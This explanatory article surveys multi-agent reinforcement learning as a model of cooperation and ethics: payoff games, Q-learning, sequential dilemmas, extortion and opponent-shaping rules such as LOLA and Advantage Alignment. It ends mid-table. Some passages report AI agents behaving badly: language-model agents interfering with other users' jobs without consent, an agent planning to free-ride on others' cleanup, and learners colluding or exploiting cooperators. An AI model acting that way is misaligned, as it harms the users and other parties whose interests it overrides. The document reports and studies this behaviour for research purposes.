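# Multi-agent reinforcement learning as a formal account of cooperative ethics: what has been modelled and what it cannot capture

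## Games, rewards and learning agents

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each program, or agent, observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. Its learning algorithm then adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. Because the agents affect one another, the best action for one depends on what the others have learned to do. Researchers have used this set-up to model parts of ethics, mostly those that concern cooperation, such as altruism, fairness, reciprocity, duty and adherence to social norms. Typically they place the agents in a game where private gain conflicts with the common good, write some moral concern into the rewards or the rules, and observe what the agents learn. Whether the result counts as morality is disputed,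 and much of the dispute is about details of the formal model.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and its relatives

The simplest piece of that machinery is the matrix game, in which two agents each choose once, simultaneously, between two actions labelled "cooperate" and "defect". An agent can earn one of four payoffs: T (temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, R when both cooperate, P when both defect, and S (sucker) for cooperating against a defector. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, T > R > P > S. The exact numbers vary between papers; *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) uses T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1. With these payoffs, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, whatever the other does. Each agent therefore earns more by defecting, but each gets 3 if both cooperate and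 only 2 if both defect.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no alternative makes someone better off without making someone else worse off. In the standard game, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium and the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto efficient. Efficiency is a rather weak standard for a moral theory, because exploitation also meets it. When the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1, any other outcome would leave the defector worse off.

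A player has two separate reasons to defect in this game. Greed is the gain from exploiting a cooperator instead of cooperating with it (T − R), and fear is the loss from cooperating with a defector instead of defecting too (P − S). Both terms refer only to payoff differences, and *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* expressly excludes any feelings they might suggest.

Two other games separate the motives. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, also known as Chicken, each agent would rather the other did an unpleasant job, but if neither does it, both get the worst payoff. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can settle for a hare alone. Tennant and colleagues give these games the following payoffs.

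| Game | T | R | P | S | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Nash equilibria (without randomising) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | both defect |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | exactly one cooperates |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | both cooperate; both defect |

A purely selfish agent will cooperate in the Stag Hunt once it is assured that its partner will too, so cooperation in a model of that game reveals very little about altruism. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, such an agent will defect even if it is certain that its partner will cooperate.

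### How an agent learns

Agents have nothing to learn from in a single round, so researchers have the same agents play each other repeatedly. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. In Tennant and colleagues' experiments, the situation, or state, is the pair of actions from the previous round. There are four such pairs, and a policy assigns an action to each. Two possible policies are "do what the other agent did last time" and "always defect".

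To compare policies, an agent needs a way to add up rewards that arrive at different times. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts relative to a reward now. With γ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 ten rounds away counts for about 1.05. After discounting, an endless run of 3s adds up to 30 and an endless run of 2s to 20, so an agent gains a lot from sustained mutual cooperation if it can find a way to achieve it.

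Q-learning is one of the standard ways to look for it. The agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, which estimates the total discounted reward from taking that action now and the best-looking actions afterwards. After each round it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. In an example with α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and a table full of zeros, the agent defects after a round of mutual cooperation while the other cooperates, and receives a reward of 4. The entry for defecting after mutual cooperation rises from 0 to 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. Cooperating would have earned 3 and an entry of 0.3, so at the start the table favours defection.

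Much later, the same entry might be 25. Suppose the agent defects again and receives 4, the highest payoff in the game, but the other agent now tends to retaliate and the best entry for the resulting state is only 20. The new evidence comes to 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22, which is 3 less than the old estimate, so the estimated value of defecting falls to 24.7 despite the high payoff. To learn this way, the agent must sometimes try actions other than the one with the highest entry in its table. Tennant and colleagues start their agents choosing entirely at random and steadily reduce the randomness to zero.

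Researchers usually build moral theory into the reward, r. Tennant and colleagues distinguish the game reward, which comes from the payoff table, from a moral reward that a designer substitutes for it. The update rule stays the same, so a "kind" agent and a selfish one learn in the same way and differ only in the reward they are trained to maximize.

The formula has no term for the other agent, so the learner treats that agent as part of its environment. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) shows that this treatment is exact while the other agents' policies stay fixed, but fails when they are learning too. The usual guarantees that Q-learning will find the best policy then no longer hold. Someone designing an agent has to regard this as a defect, but someone modelling a society may not, because people also adapt to neighbours who are adapting to them.

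The general setting for multi-agent reinforcement learning is the Markov game. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward for each agent. The probabilities and rewards depend on the current state and the actions of all the agents. Agents may see only part of the state. Each tries to maximise the expected discounted sum of its own rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is about the smallest interesting case.

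### Cooperation as a course of conduct

In a matrix game, an agent cooperates by choosing a single action, whereas sparing a fish stock or maintaining an irrigation ditch takes many actions over time. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, argued that cooperativeness is a property of policies, not of elementary actions. A step to the left is neither cooperative nor selfish, but a thousand steps may add up to one or the other. Cooperativeness is also a matter of degree, so the researcher has to choose a measure of conduct, such as how often an agent attacks its rival, and set thresholds beyond which a policy counts as cooperating or defecting, leaving some policies in between.

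Leibo and colleagues tested whether such a game is a social dilemma by estimating its four payoffs experimentally and checking them against the definition for matrix games: R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and at least one of greed (T > R) and fear (P > S). In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples and can use a beam to remove each other from play temporarily. The researchers trained some policies in conditions that produced little aggression and others in conditions that produced a lot, then paired the policies in every combination and averaged their earnings. Where the averages satisfied the inequalities, they mostly formed a Prisoner's Dilemma.

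A second game, Wolfpack, in which two wolves earn more by catching their prey together, also yielded Prisoner's Dilemmas. Cooperation takes more skill than defection in Wolfpack but less in Gathering, where a peaceful agent need only look for apples and an aggressive one has to learn to aim. A payoff matrix does not represent these differences in skill, which complicate any moral reading of the results, since an agent that fails to cooperate may simply not have learned how.

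The payoff matrix becomes unwieldy with more than two agents, so *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses a Schelling diagram instead. It plots an agent's payoffs from cooperating and from defecting against the number of other agents who cooperate. The diagram shows fear if defecting pays more when few others cooperate, and greed if it pays more when many do. The paper's two games have become standard tests.

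In Cleanup, agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect from a field. As waste builds up in a separate body of water, apples grow more slowly, and past a certain level they stop growing. Each episode starts just past that level, so no apples grow until some agent leaves the field to clean. Cleaning earns no reward, and the apples it produces go to whoever is in the field to collect them. If enough others clean, an agent does best by staying in the field, but if every agent stays, no apples grow.

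In Harvest, agents do no cleaning and again earn 1 for each apple. Apples grow back faster where other apples remain nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. Picking quickly earns each agent more at first but leaves the group with less later. In both games, an agent can also fire a beam that reduces another agent's reward. In the version that *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) uses, an agent loses 1 for firing and 50 for being hit.

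*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) describes Harvest as a problem of symmetric restraint and Cleanup as one of asymmetric provision. All agents in Harvest face the same temptation, whereas in Cleanup a few can do the cleaning for everyone, so a group can prosper and still be unfair to its cleaners. Because total reward does not show this unfairness, *OpenSocialJax* (2026), which tests current frontier models in a related game, also reports an effective number of cleaners. With five agents, this number is 5 if all contribute equally and 1 if a single agent does all the work. None of the models fully resolved the dilemma, and one agent described its plan as "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

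Some versions of Harvest replace the fine with a beam that temporarily removes the targeted agent. *Gossip Agents* (2026) reports that learners in these versions came to preserve the apples by shutting out their competitors. An observer who looked only at the state of the orchard would mistake this for restraint.

### Morality as an answer to cooperation problems

The idea that morality exists to solve problems like these is much older than the software. Hume described people settling into conventions by gradual trial and error. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), Richard Braithwaite was the first professional philosopher to apply game theory to an ethical problem, in a 1954 lecture on fair division. David Gauthier and Ken Binmore later built whole moral theories on game theory. Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that rational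 agents would accept constraints on their own self-interest, and Binmore combined classical game theory with evolution in the two volumes of *Game Theory and the Social Contract* (1994 and 1998).

In the early 1980s, Robert Axelrod ran tournaments of fixed strategies in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The success of tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's previous move, suggested that a good strategy should be willing to cooperate first and quick to stop when exploited. Brian Skyrms asked instead which strategies would spread through a population. In one of his models, pairs of agents each claim a third, a half or two thirds of a good, and get nothing if their claims add up to more than the whole. Strategies that earn more than average become more common, and from most starting mixtures the population ends up with everyone claiming half.

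In all these models, the modeller writes the strategies. In Skyrms's population, for example, an individual born claiming two thirds always claims two thirds. The modeller's choice of which strategies to include can also affect the result. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, show that a population limited to tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection cooperates more than one that contains every strategy based on the opponent's last move.

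Learning removes part of this problem. Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025) write in *Collective cooperative intelligence* that agents need not have their behaviour fixed in advance, and that in a rich environment they must discover what cooperation consists of before they can practise it. The advance is small in simple games, because the equations Skyrms used for a population also describe a single learner if the population shares are read as the probabilities of that learner's actions. The main gain is in games like Cleanup, where nobody could list the possible strategies beforehand. Learning also moves much of the modeller's discretion into the learning rule, the rewards and the many adjustable settings, which Barfuss and colleagues acknowledge can make simulations hard to interpret.

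### Explaining, building and justifying

If a group of agents learns to keep the water clean, a researcher might conclude that the result explains how cooperation arises, that it helps in building cooperative machines, or that it bears on what is right. These claims need quite different support, and papers in the field do not always make clear which one they are making.

To explain the behaviour of people or animals, a model needs a learning process that resembles theirs. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, complained that researchers often rush to prove where a learning process ends up without first justifying the process. Leibo and colleagues offer their agents only as a model of whatever part of cooperation arises by habit. They leave out conscious deliberation, which is a large omission from the standpoint of ethics.

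An engineer who ignores the resemblance and asks only whether an agent works must still specify which other agents it has to work with. Shoham and colleagues point out that a strategy is effective against some class of opponents, and that the choice of class needs to be justified. Agents that cooperate well with copies of themselves may be easily exploited by other agents, as Tennant and colleagues note happened to the prosocial agents in some earlier experiments.

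Claims about what is right are the hardest to support with a simulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates explanatory from justificatory uses of game theory, and notes that showing why a trait such as fair division would evolve does not show that it is rational to act on it. It is even further from showing that one ought to. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's work on punishment shows that once enough individuals will punish violations, almost any norm can become stable, including a cruel one. To get from "this norm survives" to "this norm is right", a researcher needs a moral premise, and in many of these models that premise is already built into the reward. An agent rewarded for equal payoffs will learn to equalise them if the algorithm works, but this is not evidence that equality is worth having.

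## Defection among agents that maximise their own reward

An agent whose reward contains no moral term can still have a reason to cooperate. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner's continued cooperation is often worth more than the large one-time payoff from defecting. Selfish learners frequently miss this gain, even when they weight future rewards heavily. Whether that counts as a moral failure depends largely on why they miss it.

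### When cooperation pays

Suppose both agents cooperate until someone defects and then defect for ever, a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger. If neither defects, each earns R in every round, which comes to R/(1 − γ) after discounting. An agent that defects now earns T once. Its partner will never cooperate again, so its best course from then on is to keep defecting and earn P, for a total of T + γP/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good if

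R/(1 − γ) ≥ T + γP/(1 − γ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ and solving for γ gives

γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

In the standard game the threshold for γ is (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 1/2. With γ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.3, but with γ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 22. The threat is credible because once each agent expects the other to defect, neither gains by cooperating.

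All this assumes that the agents do not know which round is the last. If they did, both would defect in that round, whatever had happened before. They would then have no reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round either, and so on back to the first.

Garrido-Merchán derives the same condition and draws a practical lesson from it. If the threshold is 1/2, a researcher who finds defection at γ = 0.4 and cooperation at γ = 0.6 has measured the threshold and learned little about the algorithm. Defection is harder to explain when γ is well above the threshold.

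### Why patient learners still defect

"Always defect" is also an equilibrium, at every value of γ. The folk theorem shows that if γ is high enough, almost any feasible pair of average payoffs can result from an equilibrium, provided each agent gets more than it could secure against a hostile partner (2 in the standard game). A high γ therefore allows cooperation to last once it exists, but does not guarantee that agents will reach it. People do not reliably reach it either. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) cites experiments, going back to 1978, in which the theoretical condition poorly predicted whether cooperation emerged.

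Still, the choice between the two strategies is not an even one. With γ = 0.9, an agent's total payoffs are:

| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays grim trigger | 30 | 19 |
| Agent always defects | 22 | 20 |

This is a Stag Hunt. An agent that thought its partner equally likely to play either strategy would expect 24.5 from grim trigger and 21 from defecting, so a selfish agent able to reason about whole strategies would probably take the chance. (For γ between 1/2 and 2/3, the same comparison favours defection.)

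A Q-learner does not make that comparison. It updates one entry in its table at a time, while its partner does the same. Early in training, both usually choose more or less at random. Against a partner that cooperates half the time regardless of what the agent does, defecting earns 3 on average and cooperating earns 2, so both agents correctly learn to defect. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2023) notes that when an agent plays a copy of itself and both choose at random, learning can settle only on always defecting. By the time the randomness fades, each agent faces a partner that has learned to defect, and defecting is the best reply to that partner too.

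*Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Sandholm and Crites, 1996) isolated the effect of the partner's learning by having Q-learners play either tit-for-tat or another Q-learner. All of them learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat. With the standard payoffs and γ = 0.9, optimal play would mean cooperating throughout, which earns 30, compared with about 26 for alternately defecting and cooperating and 14 for always defecting. Every type of agent had trouble against another learner, which Sandholm and Crites attributed to the other agent's changing behaviour and to its lack of a built-in policy for encouraging cooperation, which tit-for-tat has. Agents did best when they saw longer histories, stored values in a table rather than a recurrent neural network, and explored for longer.

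Exploration can also disrupt cooperation, though, because an agent that tries things out will sometimes defect by accident. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, studied agents that remember one round and never stop exploring. Grim trigger was practically absent from their simulations. A short calculation suggests that this is because accidents end cooperation between grim trigger agents far more often than they restart it. If each agent departs from its policy in 5% of rounds, a run of cooperation has about a 10% chance of ending each round. Restarting it requires both agents to cooperate by accident in the same round, which has a 1 in 400 chance. In the long run, they would both cooperate in only 2.5% of rounds.

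A more forgiving strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, cooperates after any round in which the agents made the same choice and defects after any round in which they differed. Two agents playing it recover from a slip after one round of mutual defection. Because the punishment lasts only one round, it deters defection only if γ > (T − R)/(R − P), as Bertrand and colleagues show. In the standard game that fraction equals 1, so the strategy is not an equilibrium at any discount factor below 1.

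Meylahn and Schäfer also derive a formula for the discount factor above which they expect agents to cooperate most of the time. For the standard game, this threshold is at least 2, which no discount factor can reach, so the formula predicts defection however patient the agents are. The formula is approximate, but across 13,680 combinations of payoffs and settings, it scored between 0.85 and 0.95 at distinguishing cooperative cases from uncooperative ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and always giving the same answer scores at most 0.5.

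With other payoffs, selfish learners can come to cooperate. Much of this research comes from economists who worry that pricing programs will learn to keep prices high together. Bertrand and colleagues start their agents with an inflated estimate of what cooperating after mutual defection will bring. As the agents learn how little reward defection brings, cooperation begins to look better, and they move to win-stay, lose-shift. Sharing a single table helps because both agents then change strategy at the same time. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) describes learners with no memory of past play that nevertheless cooperate much of the time, in irregular cycles, when the gains from cooperation are large. These agents cannot retaliate, so a high rate of cooperation is not evidence of reciprocity. In *Learned Collusion* (2023), agents escaped from mutual defection fairly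 often but soon returned to it, because the confusion after cooperation broke down lowered their estimates of its value.

A learner can also settle on a cooperative strategy even when the discount factor is below the threshold. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) reports a learner that settled on grim trigger at γ = 0.2, in a game where the threshold was 0.4. The learner had encountered some situations too rarely to correct its estimates of them.

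Delayed rewards also make cooperation harder to learn. Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *The Coordination Gap*, designed a game in which up to ten agents compete for a jar of honey. An agent that arrives alone receives the full reward. If several arrive together, each receives a small share, and if all arrive together, nobody receives anything. The group does best by taking turns, but Q-learners took turns less well than agents that moved at random. For learners with no memory of earlier episodes, the shortfall on one measure grew from 20% with two agents to 92% with ten. Conventional fairness scores still often exceeded 0.9 because they do not account for the order in which agents win. An agent that holds back earns nothing in that episode. With ten agents, its turn may be nine episodes away, and it will come only if the others hold back too. Q-learning has to connect that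 later reward with the decision to wait, which is harder when the other agents' behaviour keeps changing.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues trained agents that used neural networks instead of tables for 40 million steps in Gathering. Two hits from the beam remove a rival for a set time, but hitting a rival earns no reward. The researchers varied how fast apples grew back and how long a removal lasted. Agents became aggressive where apples were scarce and removals long, and stayed fairly peaceful where apples were plentiful. When an agent's aggression changed later in training, it nearly always increased.

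In Wolfpack, both wolves earn a reward if they are near the prey when one of them catches it. Increasing the bonus for joint captures, or the distance that counted as "near", made the wolves hunt together more often. Some wolves found each other first and then hunted together. In other cases, one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

In both games, agents with a higher γ defected more readily. The threshold of 1/2 would suggest the reverse, because patience there makes cooperation worthwhile. Leibo and colleagues point out that attacking in Gathering brings no reward at first but more later, when the attacker has the apples to itself. The agents also acted only on what they could currently see, so they could not remember a past attack and keep retaliating for it, as grim trigger requires.

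Larger networks, which can learn more complicated behaviour, defected less in Wolfpack but more in Gathering, where the peaceful policy is the simple one. The idea that agents defect because defecting is easier therefore fits only Wolfpack. DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a summary for general readers, adds that the Gathering result held at every level of scarcity. Giving the agents a larger store of past experience to learn from reduced defection in both games. In Gathering, practice helped them dodge the beam more than it helped them aim it.

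### Defection, free riding and exploitation

An agent that defects exploits its partner only if the partner cooperates. In the standard game, a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1, which is less than the 2 each would get if both defected. When both defect, neither profits at the other's expense. In Gathering, an agent that drives a peaceful rival off the field exploits it, whereas two agents that keep removing each other are both defecting.

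Free riding is a form of defection in which an agent leaves others to produce something that everyone shares, as when an agent in Cleanup collects apples while others clear the waste. The free rider also benefits from other agents' cooperation, but it need not leave them worse off than if nobody had cooperated. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, the free rider gets 5 and the volunteer gets 2, while both would get 1 if nobody volunteered. The split may be unfair to the volunteer, but the volunteer still gets more than it would by not volunteering.

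A researcher who tracks only the total reward will miss these differences or even get them backwards. In the standard game, mutual defection yields 4 in total and exploitation yields 5, so a group that moved from mutual defection to exploitation would seem to have improved.

### Separate agents for separate users

Groups can also fail without much defection. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested teams of language-model agents that shared a resource but each worked for a different user. They compared each team with a single coordinating agent that worked for all the users. The 77 scenarios covered four settings: a shared computing budget, a clinic's calendar, group orders and bookings, and a queue for merging code before a deadline. Teams did worse than the coordinator in all four. These agents had not learned the games by trial and error, so their failures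 may have different causes from a Q-learner's.

The computing budget was too small for everyone's jobs, so the agents had to decide which mattered most. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value when they could message one another and 7% when they could not, against 64% for the coordinator. These agents never shut down another user's job without consent. The larger problem seems to have been inaction. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Adding a leader with no jobs of its own helped at every team size, which suggests that nobody had been taking responsibility for setting priorities.

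GPT and Qwen agents interfered with other users' jobs between about four and seven times per episode. This looks like exploitation in the ordinary sense, but episodes with interference usually scored higher than other episodes of the same scenario, perhaps because the agents were clearing away less important work, though the users whose jobs they removed might still object.

In the group orders, one user asked for something specific, such as only a side dish. The agent that placed the order was nearly always sent this request, but received it in time in only 47–67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With the rule, 73% of the failed Opus 5 episodes succeeded, compared with 46% when they were rerun without it. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from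 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. Neither change made the agents less partial to their own users.

### A moral fault or a fault of learning

When two agents with γ = 0.9 settle into mutual defection, each gets 20 when it could have had 30. Both do badly by their only standard, their own reward. In a person, this would be more imprudent than wicked. The learning rule seems to be the main cause, because a learner with the same selfish reward can learn to cooperate when its partner plays tit-for-tat.

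Garrido-Merchán gives an example of failed cooperation that selfishness cannot explain, because the two agents always receive the same payoff. Each gets 10 if both choose action A, 6 if both choose B and 4 if both choose C. If one chooses A and the other B, each loses 20, and any other mismatch gives them 0. With a partner that is still choosing at random, an agent averages −3.3 from A, −4.7 from B and 1.3 from C. Independent learners therefore tend to settle on C and get 4 each instead of 10.

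This defence has limits. In a single round, or with γ below the threshold, defection maximises the agent's reward, so a better learner would defect more reliably. The same is true at any γ if the partner cooperates unconditionally. With γ = 0.9, an agent that always defects against such a partner collects 40, while the partner gets 10. This result most resembles a wrong, even though the learning rule has worked perfectly.

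It is still hard to blame the agent, because blame normally presupposes that the wrongdoer could have taken the victim's loss into account, and the Q-learning update has no term for anyone else's loss. DeepMind compares the agents in Gathering to the rational, self-interested actor of economics. The research paper more modestly describes them as models of habit, which seems closer to the truth, and acting from habit does not involve deciding to wrong someone. Whoever chose the reward and put the agent among partners it could harm is responsible. A better learning rule might help two selfish agents escape mutual defection, but it would also make each of them better at exploiting an unconditional cooperator. To prevent that, the designer has to change the reward, or the partner has to stop cooperating.

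## Reciprocity between agents that learn from each other

A cooperator can defend itself by no longer cooperating with agents that defect. If those agents are still learning, this also changes what they learn, because defecting now earns them less. Opponent shaping is learning that takes into account how an agent's actions affect what other agents learn ("opponent" means any other agent, including a potential partner). It allows agents that care only about their own reward to learn to cooperate, but it can also make them better at exploiting one another.

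### Tit-for-tat and extortion

Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other agent's previous move, never earns more than the agent it faces, but it does well because patient learners come to cooperate with it. Its main weakness is accidental defection. If one of two tit-for-tat agents defects by mistake, they take turns exploiting each other from then on, and in the standard game each averages 2.5 points per round instead of 3. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* names two later champions: generous tit-for-tat, which lets some defections pass, and win-stay, lose-shift.

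Tit-for-tat ties two agents' payoffs together evenly. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that an agent can also tie them together unevenly. Over a long game without discounting, an extortion strategy guarantees

s₁ − P = χ(s₂ − P)

whatever the other agent does. Here s₁ and s₂ are the average payoffs of the extorter and the other agent, P is the payoff from mutual defection, and χ is the extortion factor. With χ = 3, whatever the other agent gains over mutual defection, the extorter gains three times as much.

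The extorter needs to remember only the previous round. In the standard game, one strategy with χ = 3 cooperates with probability 0.8 after mutual cooperation, 0.5 after the extorter alone defected, 0.3 after the other agent alone defected, and 0 after mutual defection. Against an agent that always cooperates, the extorter cooperates in five rounds out of seven and averages 3.29, while its victim averages 2.43. If the victim always defects, both end up with 2. The victim therefore does best by cooperating every time, although this helps the extorter more. With χ = 10, full cooperation would bring the victim only 2.14, which gives it little reason to comply. With χ = 1, the same formulas yield tit-for-tat.

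Press and Dyson simulated a victim that kept making small changes to raise its own score. In all ten runs they plotted, it ended up giving the extorter the highest score the strategy allowed. A victim that understands what is happening can instead refuse to cooperate, which reduces both scores, in the hope that the extorter will lower χ. The game then becomes an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other accepts it or leaves both worse off. Refusal is useless, however, if the extorter has fixed its strategy.

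People seem to respond to whether an opponent can change its strategy. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, human subjects played against computer programs. Extortion earned more than a generous strategy when the game was long enough and the subjects knew they faced a program. Perhaps they saw no point in punishing a program whose strategy would not change.

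Two fixed extorters do badly together. If each enforces its own equation with χ = 3, both equations hold only when each agent gets 2. But if either one started learning, it would find that it could get more by cooperating.

### LOLA

Press and Dyson derived their strategies algebraically. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced LOLA, a learning rule by which an agent tries to influence the other agent. They compared LOLA agents with naive learners, which update their policies as if the other agent's policy were fixed.

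Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ the discounted totals they can expect. A naive learner changes θ₁ in whatever direction raises V₁. A LOLA agent first predicts the other agent's next learning step, and tries to raise the V₁ that will result after that step. Its update is proportional to

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η (∂V₁/∂θ₂)(∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

where η is the size of the other agent's step. The first factor in the added term measures how a change in the other agent's policy would affect agent 1's total. The second measures how a change in agent 1's policy would redirect the other agent's learning. Making cooperation conditional may bring agent 1 nothing immediately, but it gives the other agent something to gain by cooperating.

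Foerster and colleagues used payoffs 4 lower than those of the standard game, so the scores given here are theirs plus 4. Pairs of naive learners averaged 2.02 per round and pairs of LOLA agents 2.94. The LOLA agents' policies matched tit-for-tat in 81% of cases, compared with 20.8% for naive learners. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researchers were surprised to see tit-for-tat appear. When a LOLA agent met a naive learner, both did better than two naive learners did together, but the LOLA agent scored 2.72 and the naive learner 2.46.

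LOLA in its basic form requires access to the other agent's parameters. It also assumes that the other agent is naive, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. Oddly, two agents with this mistaken belief still end up cooperating, and this went unexplained for several years.

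### Advantage Alignment

LOLA also needs far too much computation to run on large models. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) assumes that agents favour actions they expect to bring high reward, and derives from this a rule that needs less computation. Agent 2's reward from an action depends partly on how agent 1 responds. If the action turned out well for agent 1, agent 1 can encourage a repeat by making what follows good for agent 2, and if it turned out badly, agent 1 can discourage a repeat by making what follows bad for agent 2.

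The rule works with advantages. An agent's advantage in a round is the total it can expect after both agents have chosen their actions, minus the total it expected beforehand. Ordinary policy-gradient learning, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, makes an action more likely in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A¹ₜ. Advantage Alignment replaces A¹ₜ with

A¹ₜ + βγ (Σₖ﹤ₜ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ) A²ₜ

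The sum in brackets measures how well earlier rounds went for agent 1, with recent rounds counting most. A²ₜ is agent 2's advantage in the current round, and β sets the strength of the added term. Agent 1 becomes more likely to take actions that benefit agent 2 when the sum is positive, and actions that harm agent 2 when it is negative.

As a simplified example in the standard game, suppose both agents currently cooperate half the time, so each expects 2.5 per round. Let γ = 0.9 and β = 2, and count only immediate payoffs and one past round. If both agents cooperated in that round, agent 1's advantage was 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. The weight on agent 2's advantage is then 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.81. Cooperating now lowers agent 1's payoff by 1 and raises agent 2's by 2, so under the rule cooperating scores −1 + 0.81 × 2 = 0.62 higher than defecting.

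| Last round | Agent 1's advantage then | Weight on agent 2's advantage now | Score for cooperating minus score for defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Only agent 1 defected | 1.5 | 2.43 | 3.86 |
| Only agent 2 defected | −1.5 | −2.43 | −5.86 |
| Both defected | −0.5 | −0.81 | −2.62 |

The rule favours cooperation in exactly the cases where agent 2 cooperated last time, which is tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues found that trained agents' policies also closely resembled tit-for-tat, and proved that LOLA implicitly relies on a similar product of advantages. The result in the example depends on the strength β, since with β = 1 the rule would favour defecting even after mutual cooperation.

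The push towards cooperation is strongest just after agent 1 has exploited agent 2. A gain is recorded in the same way however agent 1 obtained it, so this push does not represent remorse. The added term vanishes at any Nash equilibrium, so it will not change the behaviour of agents that have fully converged on always defecting.

With more than two agents, the rule becomes cruder. The version in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) sums the advantages of all the other agents and multiplies the total by the same record. As written, when one agent inflicts a loss, the added term also works against the agents that didn't cause it.

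### Language models in three dilemmas

Language models may already be inclined to cooperate in social dilemmas, because they learn from human writing and their developers train them further to behave well. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether that inclination survives reinforcement learning.

The researchers used three repeated games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they labelled the actions A and B to make the models less likely to recognise the game. In Split No-Comm, two agents divide hats, books and balls, and each type of item is worth 1 or 10 to each agent. Both agents state how many of each item they want, and if their claims exceed the supply, they receive shares in proportion to their claims. Their combined payoff is highest when each item goes to the agent that values it more. In Trust-and-Split, the agents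 divide only coins. Each agent privately holds rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The agents exchange messages before making their claims.

Piche and colleagues first trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with ordinary reinforcement learning, each playing against itself for its own reward. All of them became greedy in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they started out more cooperative but lost this tendency during training. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins.

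The researchers then trained a small Qwen model with Advantage Alignment in eight runs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the resulting agents cooperated with each other and with unconditional cooperators. Constant defectors exploited them only in the first round. The other two games gave the following average rewards per round:

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
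| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Advantage Alignment agent and cooperator | 134 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
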